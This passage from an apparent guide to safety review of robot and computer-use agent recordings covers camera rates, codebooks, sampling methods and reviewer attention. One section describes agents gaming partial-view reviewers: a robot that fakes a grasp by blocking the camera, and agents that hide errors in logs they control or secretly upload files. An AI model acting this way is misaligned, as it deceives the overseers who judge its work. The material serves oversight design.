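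Mather and Soltani both recommend faster cameras and a thicker line on the screen to show the uncertainty. Mather would treat the area inside the line as too uncertain for a reliable decision. Soltani would rule for the attacker when the lines overlap. The choice matters more in safety review, where deciding every close case in the robot's favor would lower the reported violation rate.

FIFA has added measurements that don't depend on how an official interprets the video. Its semi-automated offside system uses dedicated cameras to track players' positions. At the 2022 World Cup, the system sent its results to the video assistant referee, and at the 2026 World Cup it also sent an audio alert to the assistant referees on the pitch when a player was more than 10 centimeters offside. An earlier version gave this alert only above 50 centimeters, according to Ingenia's *Football by numbers*. Officials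 still made the closest decisions, as TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* explained before the tournament.

The 2026 system used 16 tracking cameras in each stadium and 3D scans of every player. Herald Business reports that the cameras followed 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, while a sensor in the ball took 500 readings a second. The cameras therefore recorded players' positions no more often than Mather's television footage did, but the sensor could time the kick to within two milliseconds. By Mather's reasoning, this cuts the average delay from 10 milliseconds to one and the resulting position error from 5.6 centimeters to about 0.6.

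Herald Business also says that the system detected one-millimeter differences, which is hard to believe as a claim about accuracy. A player running at 20 kilometers per hour moves 11 centimeters between two camera measurements and 1.1 centimeters between two readings from the ball, so a one-millimeter margin depends on how well the software estimates positions between measurements.

The ball sensor also detected a contact that people could not see on video. Officials disallowed Croatia's late equalizer against Portugal because the sensor had registered a touch by the forward Igor Matanović earlier in the move, which made a teammate offside. Robson (2026), in *What to know about new rules and technology*, reports the touch was undetectable even on replays. Croatia's captain, Luka Modrić, said the players had watched the videos and couldn't see any contact, according to Croatia Week's *FIFA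 explains why Croatia's late equaliser against Portugal was disallowed* (2026).

BioBioChile's *Sentí un ligero contacto* (2026) reports that Matanović thought he had felt the ball lightly brush his hair. This is only weak support for the sensor's reading, because he also said that he wasn't sure and had asked the referee, who told him there had been contact. If the sensor was right, a whole team studied the footage and agreed on the wrong answer.

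In another match, Norway's players said that the ball had hit an overhead camera cable before England scored. FIFA argued that it had not, because the sensor showed no peak while the ball was in the air. This argument works only if even a light brush against the cable would have produced a peak. A robotics team should find the lightest touch that a force sensor reliably registers before using it to rule out contact.

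Tracking data can also provide a view that no camera recorded. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) describes a 3D reconstruction of the match that officials could use to check whether an attacker had blocked the goalkeeper's view of the ball. The system supplied the players' positions, and the officials judged whether an offside player who never touched the ball had interfered with play.

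### Acts that never reach the screen

Recordings of computer-use agents often have much longer gaps between frames than robot videos do. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* describes videos made from one screenshot after each action, played at one frame per second. Two consecutive screenshots may have been taken half a second or two minutes apart, but the video shows them one second apart in both cases.

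The screenshots come at a fixed point in the agent's cycle, so a security warning that opens when the agent clicks and closes before the next screenshot will be missing every time. The formula for brief events therefore doesn't apply here. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* lists short-lived dialog boxes and small text edits among the changes that can decide a verdict. It also notes that automatic judges often work from screenshots shrunk to save memory, and that shrinking can hide these changes. A continuous, full-resolution screen recording would show the warning if it stayed up longer than the frame interval.

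Some acts never appear on the screen. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, and the agent might run a script that tidies it but also uploads it to an outside server. The recording would show a command and then a tidy spreadsheet. A reviewer could find the upload by reading the script, if it was ever visible, but a record of network connections would show it directly. Similarly, a record of file changes would show files that a program changed or deleted in the background.

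Text logs can have the same weakness if the agent controls what goes into them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them. A reviewer reading the log then can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never attempted. The operating system or a separate machine should therefore keep the records used for safety review, and the agent should have no permission to change them.

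### Training that rewards what looks right

When developers train an agent on reviewers' verdicts, gaps in the recording can change how the agent behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used way to train agents on human judgments. People chose between pairs of short clips, a model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to score well with that model. People needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior.

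OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The robot could learn this behavior without intending to deceive anyone, because a false grasp looked like a real one from that camera position and people rewarded both. The false grasp was presumably easier to learn.

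During training, a blind spot is worse than an equal number of random mistakes. A reviewer who misses one collision in five at random still penalizes every kind of collision most of the time. If the robot's arm hides a glass from the camera, collisions with that glass go unpenalized, and training can make them more common. A camera position that is good enough for testing a finished policy may therefore be unsuitable for training.

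In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model of this problem, the reviewer sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the run by its expected value under that belief. Training then maximizes the expected score instead of the true value.

For example, suppose the kitchen robot can take a slow route in full view of the camera or a fast route on which its arm hides the glass. A fast run is worth 1 if it is clean and −4 if the robot hits the glass. A slow run never hits the glass and is worth 0.7. If the reviewer believes the robot hits the glass in a share q of fast runs, every fast run gets a score of (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4), or 1 − 5q. When q is below 6%, this score is more than 0.7, so training favors the fast route.

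That calculation does not use the true collision rate. If the robot hits the glass in half of its fast runs, those runs are worth −1.5 on average, but a reviewer who assumes a rate of 5% will still give each one 0.75. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the reviewer overestimates the trained policy more than the best policy and also gives the trained policy a higher score.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If only 1% of fast runs hit the glass, the fast route is worth 0.95 and is the better choice. A reviewer who assumes 10% gives it a score of 0.5, so training favors the slow route. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. A safety team might accept this loss, since people can check a robot that stays in view.

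"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that, under certain assumptions, if training favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened in a run determines what the reviewer sees, with no random noise, and that the reviewer chooses between runs by their expected value, apart from some random variation. The paper describes its assumptions as optimistic, since real reviewers have other biases too.

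One remedy is for training to account for what the reviewer could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial reviewer whose beliefs they knew exactly. It produced the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training failed in all four. In the remaining one, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback could not show how much the reviewer would have minded the suppression. The correction is also harder to apply to real people, whose beliefs about hidden events are unknown and vary.

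Evidence from language models has appeared since the false-grasp case. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from evaluators with partial information or limited time led to deceptive behavior. Developers have also begun to replace the human viewer with a model. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* presents one that judges task success from the instruction and the video alone, with 84.7% accuracy. Two runs with the same instruction and identical videos get the same score, even if one of them also uploaded a private file, so training an agent on that score would not discourage the upload.

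Other remedies give the evaluator more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many verdicts from partial recordings with a few from complete records, which take more work to obtain. They also suggest asking the agent what happened, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers truthfully.

Teams could also keep one source of evidence, such as a second camera or a contact sensor, out of training and use it only for checking. If reviewers see fewer collisions while the sensor registers as many as before, the policy has probably learned to collide where the camera can't see.

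### What to record for each constraint

A team can choose its recording method by asking what evidence would settle a disputed case under each rule. The suggestions in the table are inferences from the arithmetic and the cases above.

| Type of constraint | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final state | No pan handle may stick out over the edge of the stove | Video from one well-placed camera, continuing after the task ends |
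| Order of actions | The robot must remove a bottle from a can before lifting the can | Video from one camera with a clear view of both objects |
| No contact with an object that the arm may hide | The elbow must not strike a glass | Video from two or more angles, with a contact sensor if the verdicts will train the robot |
| No contact, however brief | The gripper must not touch a sterile tray | A contact sensor, with high-frame-rate video to show what touched what |
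| Minimum distance | The arm must stay five centimeters from a laptop | Side-on video at a high frame rate, or tracked positions of both the arm and the laptop |
| Maximum force | The gripper must not squeeze a fruit too hard | A force sensor |
| Correct response to a warning | The agent must not dismiss a security alert | Continuous screen recording, with a log of the agent's clicks |
| No unauthorized changes or transfers | The agent must not delete or upload files | File and network logs that the agent cannot edit |

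Where a higher frame rate would solve the problem, the camera needs at least k/d frames per second to guarantee k frames of an event lasting d seconds. To limit the movement of an object traveling at speed v to a distance e between frames, it needs at least v/e frames per second. For an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second and a tolerance of half a centimeter, that is 100 frames per second. Exposure must also be short, or the extra frames will be blurred.

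Telemetry is easiest to get in simulation, where Luo and colleagues' software can read an object's support, tilt and movement directly. On a real robot, a team may have to estimate these quantities from cameras, and the estimates can be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that automatic rules are easy to apply once such data exist, but that the results are only as good as the data.

Sensor data is also incomplete. A force sensor in the gripper won't register a collision at the elbow, and joint positions show where the arm was but not where the glass was. Video helps fill these gaps if its clock matches the telemetry's. If the two are 100 milliseconds apart, an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second will appear five centimeters from where it was when the sensor registered the contact.

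The simplest way to check a recording setup is to stage violations. A team could make the robot brush a glass at its normal working speed, in several places and with different amounts of force, then look for each contact in the video and the sensor data. If people who know when and where a contact happened can't find it in the video, reviewers who don't know won't find it either.

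## Writing rules that reviewers can apply alike

Two reviewers can watch the same clear footage and disagree because they have different rules in mind. If both check that a robot stays away from a person's hand, one might flag a gripper that passes 15 centimeters away, while the other flags only contact. A codebook, the written rules for what counts as a violation, should settle which rule applies before anyone starts watching.

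### From a constraint to a codebook entry

Suppose the kitchen robot is putting away dishes next to a person chopping vegetables. A codebook entry for the person's hand might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observable act | Any part of the robot, or anything it is holding, comes too close to the person's hand, from fingertips to wrist |
| Threshold | Less than 10 centimeters between the nearest surfaces |
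| Start | The first frame with a gap under 10 centimeters |
| End | The gap returns to 10 centimeters or more and stays there for one second |
| Exclusions | The person reaches for an object that the robot is handing over, or touches a robot that is standing still |
| Borderline case that counts | The person reaches across the robot's path and the robot keeps moving |
| Borderline case that does not count | The robot stops 12 centimeters away, and the person then brushes against it |
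| Cannot tell from this view | Something hides the hand or the nearest part of the robot, or the gap is too close to 10 centimeters to judge |

The ten-centimeter limit is only an example. A team could work out a real one from how far the robot travels before it stops. An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second covers ten centimeters in 0.2 seconds.

The entry defines the start by distance because people, including the HomeSafe-Bench annotators, find it hard to judge when a movement becomes dangerous. The one-second rule for the end keeps reviewers from counting one intrusion as several when the arm hovers around the limit.

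A rule's exceptions can take up more space than the rule itself. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) sets safety rules for robot arms in two simulators and uses software to check each run against them. One rule forbids unsafe contact, but a robot can't do housework without touching things, so the rule allows contact with, among other things, the object the robot is moving, the handle it has to pull and the shelf where the object belongs. It also ignores contact that already exists when the recording starts, until that contact breaks.

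Examples clarify cases that a definition leaves open. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Example Behavior Measurement Project* defines "in seat" for a boy at circle time as sitting on the floor, in his own space, on his buttocks or legs. Kneeling might or might not fit this definition. The examples include sitting on his knees but exclude kneeling on one knee with the other foot on the floor and moving around on his knees.

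The most useful clips for a safety codebook are probably those close to the limit. Software can find them if it has a record of positions. Wan and colleagues describe a score called the satisfaction margin, which is positive when a run satisfies a rule, negative when it breaks the rule, and near zero in close cases. For the hand rule, the margin is the smallest gap minus 10 centimeters, so a run with a smallest gap of 12 centimeters scores +2 and one with 9 centimeters scores −1.

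A duration threshold can change a rule's meaning. Huang and colleagues count a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, which is one second. They chose this tolerance because it was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so the rule excludes most contacts by design. A robot could brush a glass for 30 milliseconds without violating the rule.

When Huang and colleagues raised the tolerance from one second to two, the software's agreement with 100 human-checked verdicts fell from 100% to 75%. This is a reason not to raise the tolerance, but it is little evidence on whether to lower it. Most of the checked cases were violations the software had flagged at the one-second setting, so they can't show whether people would also object to shorter contacts.

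A codebook should record the reason for each threshold, so that people know which ones they can reasonably change. Huang and colleagues based some of their thresholds on data. In their recordings, false signals that an object had become stable lasted one or two frames and real periods of stability lasted at least seven, so a cutoff of five frames separates them. Contact durations had no such gap, so the one-second tolerance is a judgment about what matters.

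The team also needs a rule for counting "cannot tell" verdicts. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 runs label 30 unsafe, 900 safe and 70 "cannot tell". If the safe and unsafe labels are right, the violation rate is between 3% and 10%. Dropping the 70 runs gives 3.2%, which is correct only if violations are as common in those runs as in the rest. That is doubtful, since a robot reaching around a person may come close to the person's hand while hiding it from the camera.

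The reviewers who checked SafeManip's verdicts could confirm or dispute them, or answer "unsure" or "unverifiable." A codebook could use a similar pair of codes to separate footage that doesn't show the event from rules that don't cover it. The codes would then indicate whether a case calls for a better camera or clearer wording.

### Formal rules as a test of the wording

SafeManip's rules are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Software first samples the simulator's record 20 times per second of simulated time and turns each sample into yes-or-no facts, such as "the robot is holding the cup". The formulas combine these facts with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, one formula requires that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp remains stable until the robot releases it.

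A program converts each formula into a state machine, which reads the facts one step at a time and records a violation as soon as they break the rule. A second formula defines when the situation has recovered, so the program can resume checking and count repeated violations in the same run.

Huang and colleagues began with ten readable rules and found that most produced wrong verdicts when the software applied them literally. The final version has 20 rules. The table lists some of the problems and how the team dealt with them.

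| Original rule | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a stable grasp until release | A run that ends while the robot is still holding the object has no release, so it counts as a violation | A run may end with the object still in the gripper |
| Keep a stable grasp until release | An object that slips out and lands looks as if the robot released it | A separate rule requires signs of a deliberate release, such as an opening gripper |
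| A released object must eventually settle | "Eventually" can fail only at the last frame | The object must settle within five seconds |
| After touching raw food, touch nothing clean until sanitized | The simulated robot has no way to sanitize anything | The robot may not touch clean things for more than a second during the rest of the run |

Human reviewers would run into the same gaps. One might pass a run that ends with the cup still in the gripper, and another might fail it because the robot never put the cup down. People resolve such cases without noticing that they have made a choice, but software applies the rule literally and produces an obviously wrong result. Translating a rule into logic is therefore a useful test of its wording, even if the team never runs the software.

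The hand rule could translate to "always, if the gap is under ten centimeters, a handover is in progress". Whoever writes the program would have to decide when a handover begins and ends, which the table entry above still leaves vague.

A precise rule can still be a poor one. SafeManip checks for a slipping object by comparing its position in the gripper from one frame to the next, and allows up to three centimeters of movement. A bottle sliding through the fingers at ten centimeters per second moves half a centimeter per frame, so this check wouldn't flag it. The rule about deliberate release might catch the bottle once it fell. Anyone who reads the definition can find this weakness, which would be much harder with an instruction to "hold objects securely".

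Formal rules also make it easier to see when two rules penalize the same act. Huang and colleagues left hygiene out of the safe placement rule because the contamination rule already covers it. They also interpret contamination as a feature of the tasks, many of which begin with raw food touching boards and plates.

People checked 100 of SafeManip's verdicts on recordings of human-operated robots, including all 81 violations and 19 of the passes, and confirmed every one. This is good evidence that the software applies its rules as intended, but weaker evidence that reviewers would reach the same verdicts alone, because they could see the software's verdict and a timeline of the facts behind it. The sample of passes is also small. Even if 15% of passes were wrong, a sample of 19 would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

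Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how much accuracy the software would lose on a real robot, where it would have to rely on sensors instead of the simulator's exact record.

### Recording events, intervals or instants

The codebook must also specify how reviewers record what they see. Behavioral researchers mostly use three methods. In event recording, the observer notes every occurrence of a behavior, and its start and end if duration matters. In partial-interval recording, the observer divides the session into short intervals and notes whether the behavior happened at any time in each one. In momentary time sampling, the observer notes only whether the behavior is happening at set moments. For example, *Suggestions for teaching time sampling* (Association for Behavior Analysis International, 2024) describes a study in which observers checked every 15 seconds whether children were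 completing their schoolwork.

Suppose a robot comes too close to a person's hand three times in a one-minute run: from 8 to 11 seconds, from 23 to 24 seconds and from 47 to 49 seconds. It is too close for six seconds in total, or 10% of the run.

| Method | What the reviewer records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event recording | The start and end of each intrusion | 3 intrusions, 10% of the time |
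| Partial-interval recording | Any intrusion in each 10-second interval | 4 of 6 intervals, or 67% |
| Momentary time sampling | An intrusion in progress at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds | 1 of 6 instants, or 17% |

Partial intervals greatly overstate the duration because even a one-second intrusion counts as a whole interval, and the first intrusion counts as two. Momentary sampling comes closer to the true 10% but misses two of the three intrusions. Sampling at 5, 15, 25 seconds and so on would have missed all three.

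*Four methods for analyzing partial interval recording data* (Pustejovsky and Swan, 2014) gives a formula for the overstatement. If a behavior takes up a share s of the time and starts r times per second, and the gaps between occurrences are always longer than the interval length L, the expected share of marked intervals is s + rL. Here that is 0.10 + (3/60) × 10, or 60%. The table's 67% differs because it depends on where the interval boundaries fall. When some gaps are shorter than the interval, the overstatement is smaller because two occurrences can fall in the same interval.

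The result therefore mixes how long a behavior lasts with how often it starts, so an increase can look like a decrease, or the reverse. Pustejovsky and Swan simulated a child whose disruptive episodes lasted 6 seconds on average, with 12 seconds between them. After a change in teaching, the episodes lasted 20 seconds, with 30 seconds between them. The share of time the child was disruptive rose from 33% to 40%, but the share of marked intervals fell from 89% to 68%. A robot that approached people's hands less often but stayed there longer could likewise look safer.

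Momentary sampling, like a low frame rate, misses brief events that fall between samples. Sampling every ten seconds catches a one-second intrusion only 10% of the time.

Much of the research compares how well these methods estimate duration. In *Interval Sampling Methods and Measurement Error*, Wirth, Slaven and Taylor review work from the 1970s and 1980s by Powell and colleagues, who found large, inconsistent errors with intervals and favored momentary sampling. In a 1986 computer simulation, Harrop and Daniels found that momentary sampling estimated the amount of behavior more accurately, but partial intervals were better at detecting a change in it, according to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Methods of time sampling*.

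Wirth and colleagues ran a larger simulation, covering events of 1 to 256 seconds and intervals of 15 to 450 seconds. Powell had compared partial-interval recording to a yardstick that keeps changing length, but in the simulation its error was more consistent, like that of a yardstick that is always too long. The error in momentary sampling varied. Both methods were accurate when the interval was no longer than the event. For a half-second violation, that would mean checking at least twice a second.

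Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez (2022), in *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods*, simulated a behavior that took up only 3.3% of the time. With 50-second intervals, partial-interval recording marked the behavior as present in every interval. Momentary sampling was almost exactly right when averaged across sessions, but it missed the behavior entirely in some of them. *Identifying Issues and Concerns With the Use of Interval-Based Systems* similarly found that momentary sampling gives variable results in short sessions, and most robot rollouts are far shorter than the sessions in these studies.

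Simulations leave out the observers' own mistakes. *Accuracy of observational data* (1982) had people score recorded behavior, and those using momentary sampling made no more errors than those using intervals. The choice of method also matters less for some purposes. Sam, Reszka and colleagues (2015) compared all three methods on infrequent social behavior in 100 preschool children with autism, and the results were strongly related. But methods can rank children similarly and still give different amounts of behavior for each child.

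Time sampling remains common. *A Review of Measurement Characteristics Within Single-Case Designs in Special Education* (Enders, King and colleagues, 2024) found it in a fifth of 1,425 articles. Correcting the data afterwards is difficult without knowing how long the events lasted. *Partial-Interval Recording and Estimates of Duration in Meta-analyses* (King, Rodgers and Enders, 2025) tried corrections based on several plausible durations. Conclusive results changed little, but inconclusive ones were left with a wide range of possible outcomes.

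Event recording is the best default for safety review, because one brief violation can decide the verdict and reviewers can pause the video to mark it. *Using Interval-Based Systems to Measure Behavior in Early Childhood Special Education* (Lane and Ledford, 2014) also recommends it for counting behavior. Momentary sampling could estimate how much time a robot spends near people over many hours of operation. Intervals may help with rare, brief events, as Brereton and colleagues suggest. For example, a reviewer could note after every ten seconds of video whether the event occurred, then go back and mark the exact time of anything they saw.

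Labeling a whole run "unsafe" if it contains any violation is partial-interval recording, with the run as the interval. Longer runs have more chances to be unsafe, so comparing violation rates between short and long tasks can mislead. In SafeManip's kitchen simulator, the share of runs with a violation rose fivefold, from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. Violations per opportunity, such as per grasp or release, rose by a factor of about 2.5, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

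### One broad question or several narrow ones

A reviewer can answer one broad question, "was this safe?", or a narrow question for each constraint. The broad question is quicker to answer, but it leaves the reviewer to decide which rules apply and how serious a breach must be to count as unsafe. Pustejovsky and Swan make a similar distinction between recording a defined behavior, which requires little inference, and using a rating scale, which requires a more abstract overall judgment.

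The broad question can also hide disagreement. Suppose a robot carries a knife too close to someone's hand and then leaves a drawer open at knee height. One reviewer notices only the knife, and the other only the drawer. Both answer "unsafe", so they appear to agree, although each missed a violation. If they answered a separate question for each hazard, they would disagree on both, and the team could see what each had missed.

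A narrow question should cover only one hazard. "Did the robot hold the cup securely and put it down safely?" has no clear answer if the robot holds the cup well and then drops it. For a similar reason, Huang and colleagues use separate checks for a stable grasp and a deliberate release and count each separately, so the results show which part went wrong.

Narrow questions take longer and give reviewers more chances to raise false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions on safe runs, and the errors are independent, ten questions produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of those runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A team can limit the number of questions by asking only those that apply to the task. For example, a run with no person in view doesn't need the hand question.

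There is little direct evidence on how much narrow questions improve reviewers' agreement about agent videos. Such questions probably help most with constraints that have a clear physical threshold. Questions about whether a user would accept a side effect will still require judgment, even when the team words them narrowly.

### Named hazards and open-ended review

Even a complete set of narrow questions covers only the hazards someone thought of. The low miss rate in SafeStage, for example, applies only to hazards reviewers knew to look for. A reviewer watching the bottle on the coffee can might not notice the robot's elbow pushing a plate off the table. Only open-ended review, where reviewers report anything that seems wrong, can find a hazard nobody listed.

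An early test of open-ended review used AI models as the reviewers. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *"Task Success" is not Enough*, collected 175 videos of household tasks and built 114 test cases from them. In the undesirable runs, the gripper completed the task but did something wrong, such as handing someone scissors points first. Each case also included a satisfactory run to test for false alarms. For safety and convenience, the team made most of the videos with a hand-operated grabber and cropped out the person holding it.

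GPT-4V, a now outdated OpenAI model, received up to 30 frames from each video and commented freely on anything undesirable. It identified 69% of the most serious problems that people had listed, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Many of the invalid ones described events that had not happened. When Guan and colleagues told the model which of the events it mentioned had occurred, more than 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid, and it missed few of the problems it had found before.

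The 62% and 98% figures credit the model for valid criticisms that the annotators had not listed, while the 69% figure covers only problems that people had already noticed. The study therefore can't show how many unexpected hazards remained undiscovered. It also had no comparison in which the model was told what hazard to look for, so it doesn't show how much this would have helped.

People probably invent fewer events than GPT-4V did, but checking each suspicion against the recording should help them too. A team could combine open-ended review with narrow questions as follows.

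1. The reviewer watches the run knowing the task but without the list of hazards, and notes the time of anything that looks dangerous.
2. The reviewer then answers a narrow question for each constraint that applies, replaying the video where necessary.
3. The reviewer checks each note from the first viewing against the footage. If the event happened and the codebook covers it, it counts as a violation. If the codebook doesn't cover it, the reviewer reports it as a possible new hazard.
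4. Whoever maintains the codebook decides whether to add a rule, and the team checks earlier runs that it had labeled safe against any new rule.

The open viewing comes first because a list of hazards would probably draw reviewers' attention to the items on it. If watching every run twice is impractical, the team could do the open viewing on a random sample. Suppose an unlisted hazard occurs in 1% of runs and reviewers notice it half the time. The chance of finding it in any one open viewing is then 0.5%, and the team needs about 600 viewings for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

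## Attention limits and rare violations

A reviewer with clear footage and a precise codebook can still miss a violation in the middle of the screen. Psychologists have studied three causes. Attention declines over long periods of monitoring, people busy with one task overlook things unrelated to it, and people report an event less readily when it is rare. Most of the experiments used radar displays, X-rays, road videos or security footage, so any estimate of the size of these effects for agent video is an inference.

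### Attention over a long session

Norman Mackworth studied radar operators during the Second World War and found that they detected fewer targets the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. To study it in the laboratory, Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. If that decline is relative, it would reduce a reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 68%.

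The cause of the decline is less clear. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that since the early 1960s researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether observers lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports the argument that much of the decline comes from a stricter criterion, which people adopt as their motivation and effort fade. Many experiments can't settle the question because their tasks produce too few false alarms, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out.

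Image quality may matter more as a session goes on. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which observers had to distinguish a person reaching for a gun from one reaching for a hairdryer. Detection declined over time when the images were degraded, but not when they were clear. If a team shrinks its videos to save storage, its reviewers may therefore miss more violations late in a session than early on.

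These were mostly live tasks, in which a target appeared once and could not be replayed. Reviewers of recordings can pause and rewind, which probably reduces the decline, though tired reviewers may not bother. Nobody seems to have established how long a session of reviewing agent video should last. Half an hour followed by a break is a reasonable starting point, since detection can fall noticeably within that time.

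A team can check its own data for a decline in detection during a session. If it shuffles the clips, violations are equally likely at the start and end, so reviewers should flag about the same share of clips in both. If they flag fewer towards the end, the sessions are probably too long.

### Missing the unexpected

Attention can also fail in the first minute through inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, either a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Näsholm and colleagues report that 56% of viewers missed the gorilla and 35% missed the woman.

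Drew, Võ and Wolfe had radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules while an image of a gorilla faded in and out. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists and all the untrained observers failed to report it. Many of the radiologists had looked straight at it, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026). A record of where reviewers looked would therefore not show what they had noticed.

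Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, but a safety reviewer's instructions cover violations. In an experiment closer to safety review, Näsholm and colleagues asked 84 soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras, and 87 civilians, to watch staged surveillance footage and describe aloud anything suspicious. In the main scene, people shoved one another, seemed to deal drugs and stole a bicycle, while a woman appeared at the back for nine seconds. In one version she put down a parcel and left, and in the other she walked through dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder.

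Overall, 66% of viewers missed her. The miss rate was 79% among those who saw the pirate version and 55% among those who saw the parcel version, even though a parcel is the sort of thing a security guard should report. All 20 people in a pilot test who knew what to look for spotted her, so she was easy enough to see. The viewers' live descriptions showed the same pattern as their later answers, so they had not simply forgotten seeing her.

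Reviewers told to report anything unsafe may therefore miss a violation when something more striking is happening. If the kitchen robot drops a plate while its elbow pushes a glass towards the edge of the counter, the reviewer may report only the plate. In a related problem, radiologists become less likely to find a second abnormality once they have found one.

Experience doesn't reliably help. The soldiers in Näsholm and colleagues' study were no less prone to inattentional blindness than the civilians. In an earlier study by Memmert, experienced basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla, but Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen suggest that the analysts had learned to filter out irrelevant information. Knowing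 an activity well may free some attention for other things, while long practice at one narrow search may leave less. Years of judging grasps could affect a robot operator's attention in either way.

### Judging success and safety in one viewing

Many reviewers have to judge both whether the agent completed its task and whether it did so safely. A reviewer checking whether a plate reaches the cupboard watches the gripper and the plate, and may miss the elbow striking a glass elsewhere in the frame. Reviewers who judge both questions in one viewing probably miss more violations than reviewers who judge only safety, but this is an inference, since no agent study appears to have compared the two. Luo and colleagues asked their SafeStage reviewers only about safety, so the low miss rate they found may not carry over to a combined review.

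Shin cites some supporting evidence from medicine. In one study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity in the eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) describes experiments in which people searched pictures for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for broad categories, such as any animal. They missed more of the broad targets, especially when they searched for both kinds together. In *How did I miss that?*, when only a fifth of the targets were broad, people missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific ones. A reviewer who watches a rollout video for anything unsafe is looking for a broad and usually rare target, while checking that the plate is in the cupboard is more like looking for a specific one.

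Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to how people process a scene. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, which is long enough to identify only some of the objects in view. The visual system also stops processing an object if recognizing it takes too long. Recognizing something as "an animal" takes more evidence than recognizing one particular shoe, so people are more likely to move on before they recognize the animal.

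*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a similar narrowing of attention in people watching a computer-use agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The 22 participants, who didn't know what the study was about, did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed with the agent.

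People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of answers after watching the agent and 59% after doing the task themselves. That difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from at most 176 answers. In interviews, several people said they had paid attention only to the product the agent chose and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the page. One recalled that after the agent clicked on an item, "I did not even see other ones."

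People still avoided more of the manipulations when they were watching. The avoidance rate was higher on ten websites, the same on four and lower on two. Operator accounts for part of this, because it had avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People also tended to stop a task whenever the agent did something odd, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without identifying the manipulation. This works for a user who can cancel a purchase, but a reviewer has to identify which rule the agent broke.

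Automatic reviewers may also need a separate question about safety. Shin gave four AI models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases. When asked for all significant findings, they mentioned it almost every time. In a test on 24 cases, a separate open-ended check recovered every finding the models had left out. A model asked only about task success may similarly leave out unsafe behavior, though it would be following a narrow instruction rather than getting distracted the way a person does.

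Reviewers probably can't tell when they need a second look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Asking reviewers to rewatch only the runs they feel unsure about would therefore fail to catch many of the violations they missed the first time.

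Reviewing safety separately from task success need not double the work. The last few seconds of video often show whether a robot completed its task, so only the safety reviewer has to watch the whole run. If one person does both, it is probably better to judge safety first, before a successful ending makes the run look acceptable. The safety reviewer can follow the order suggested in the previous section, first watching without specific questions in mind and then answering the narrow ones.

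A team could test this by giving the same simulated rollouts to two groups, one judging success and safety together and the other judging safety alone. Each group would need to judge about 200 violations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. Both groups should have the same total viewing time, because otherwise the safety-only group might do better just by looking for longer.

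### Several screens at once

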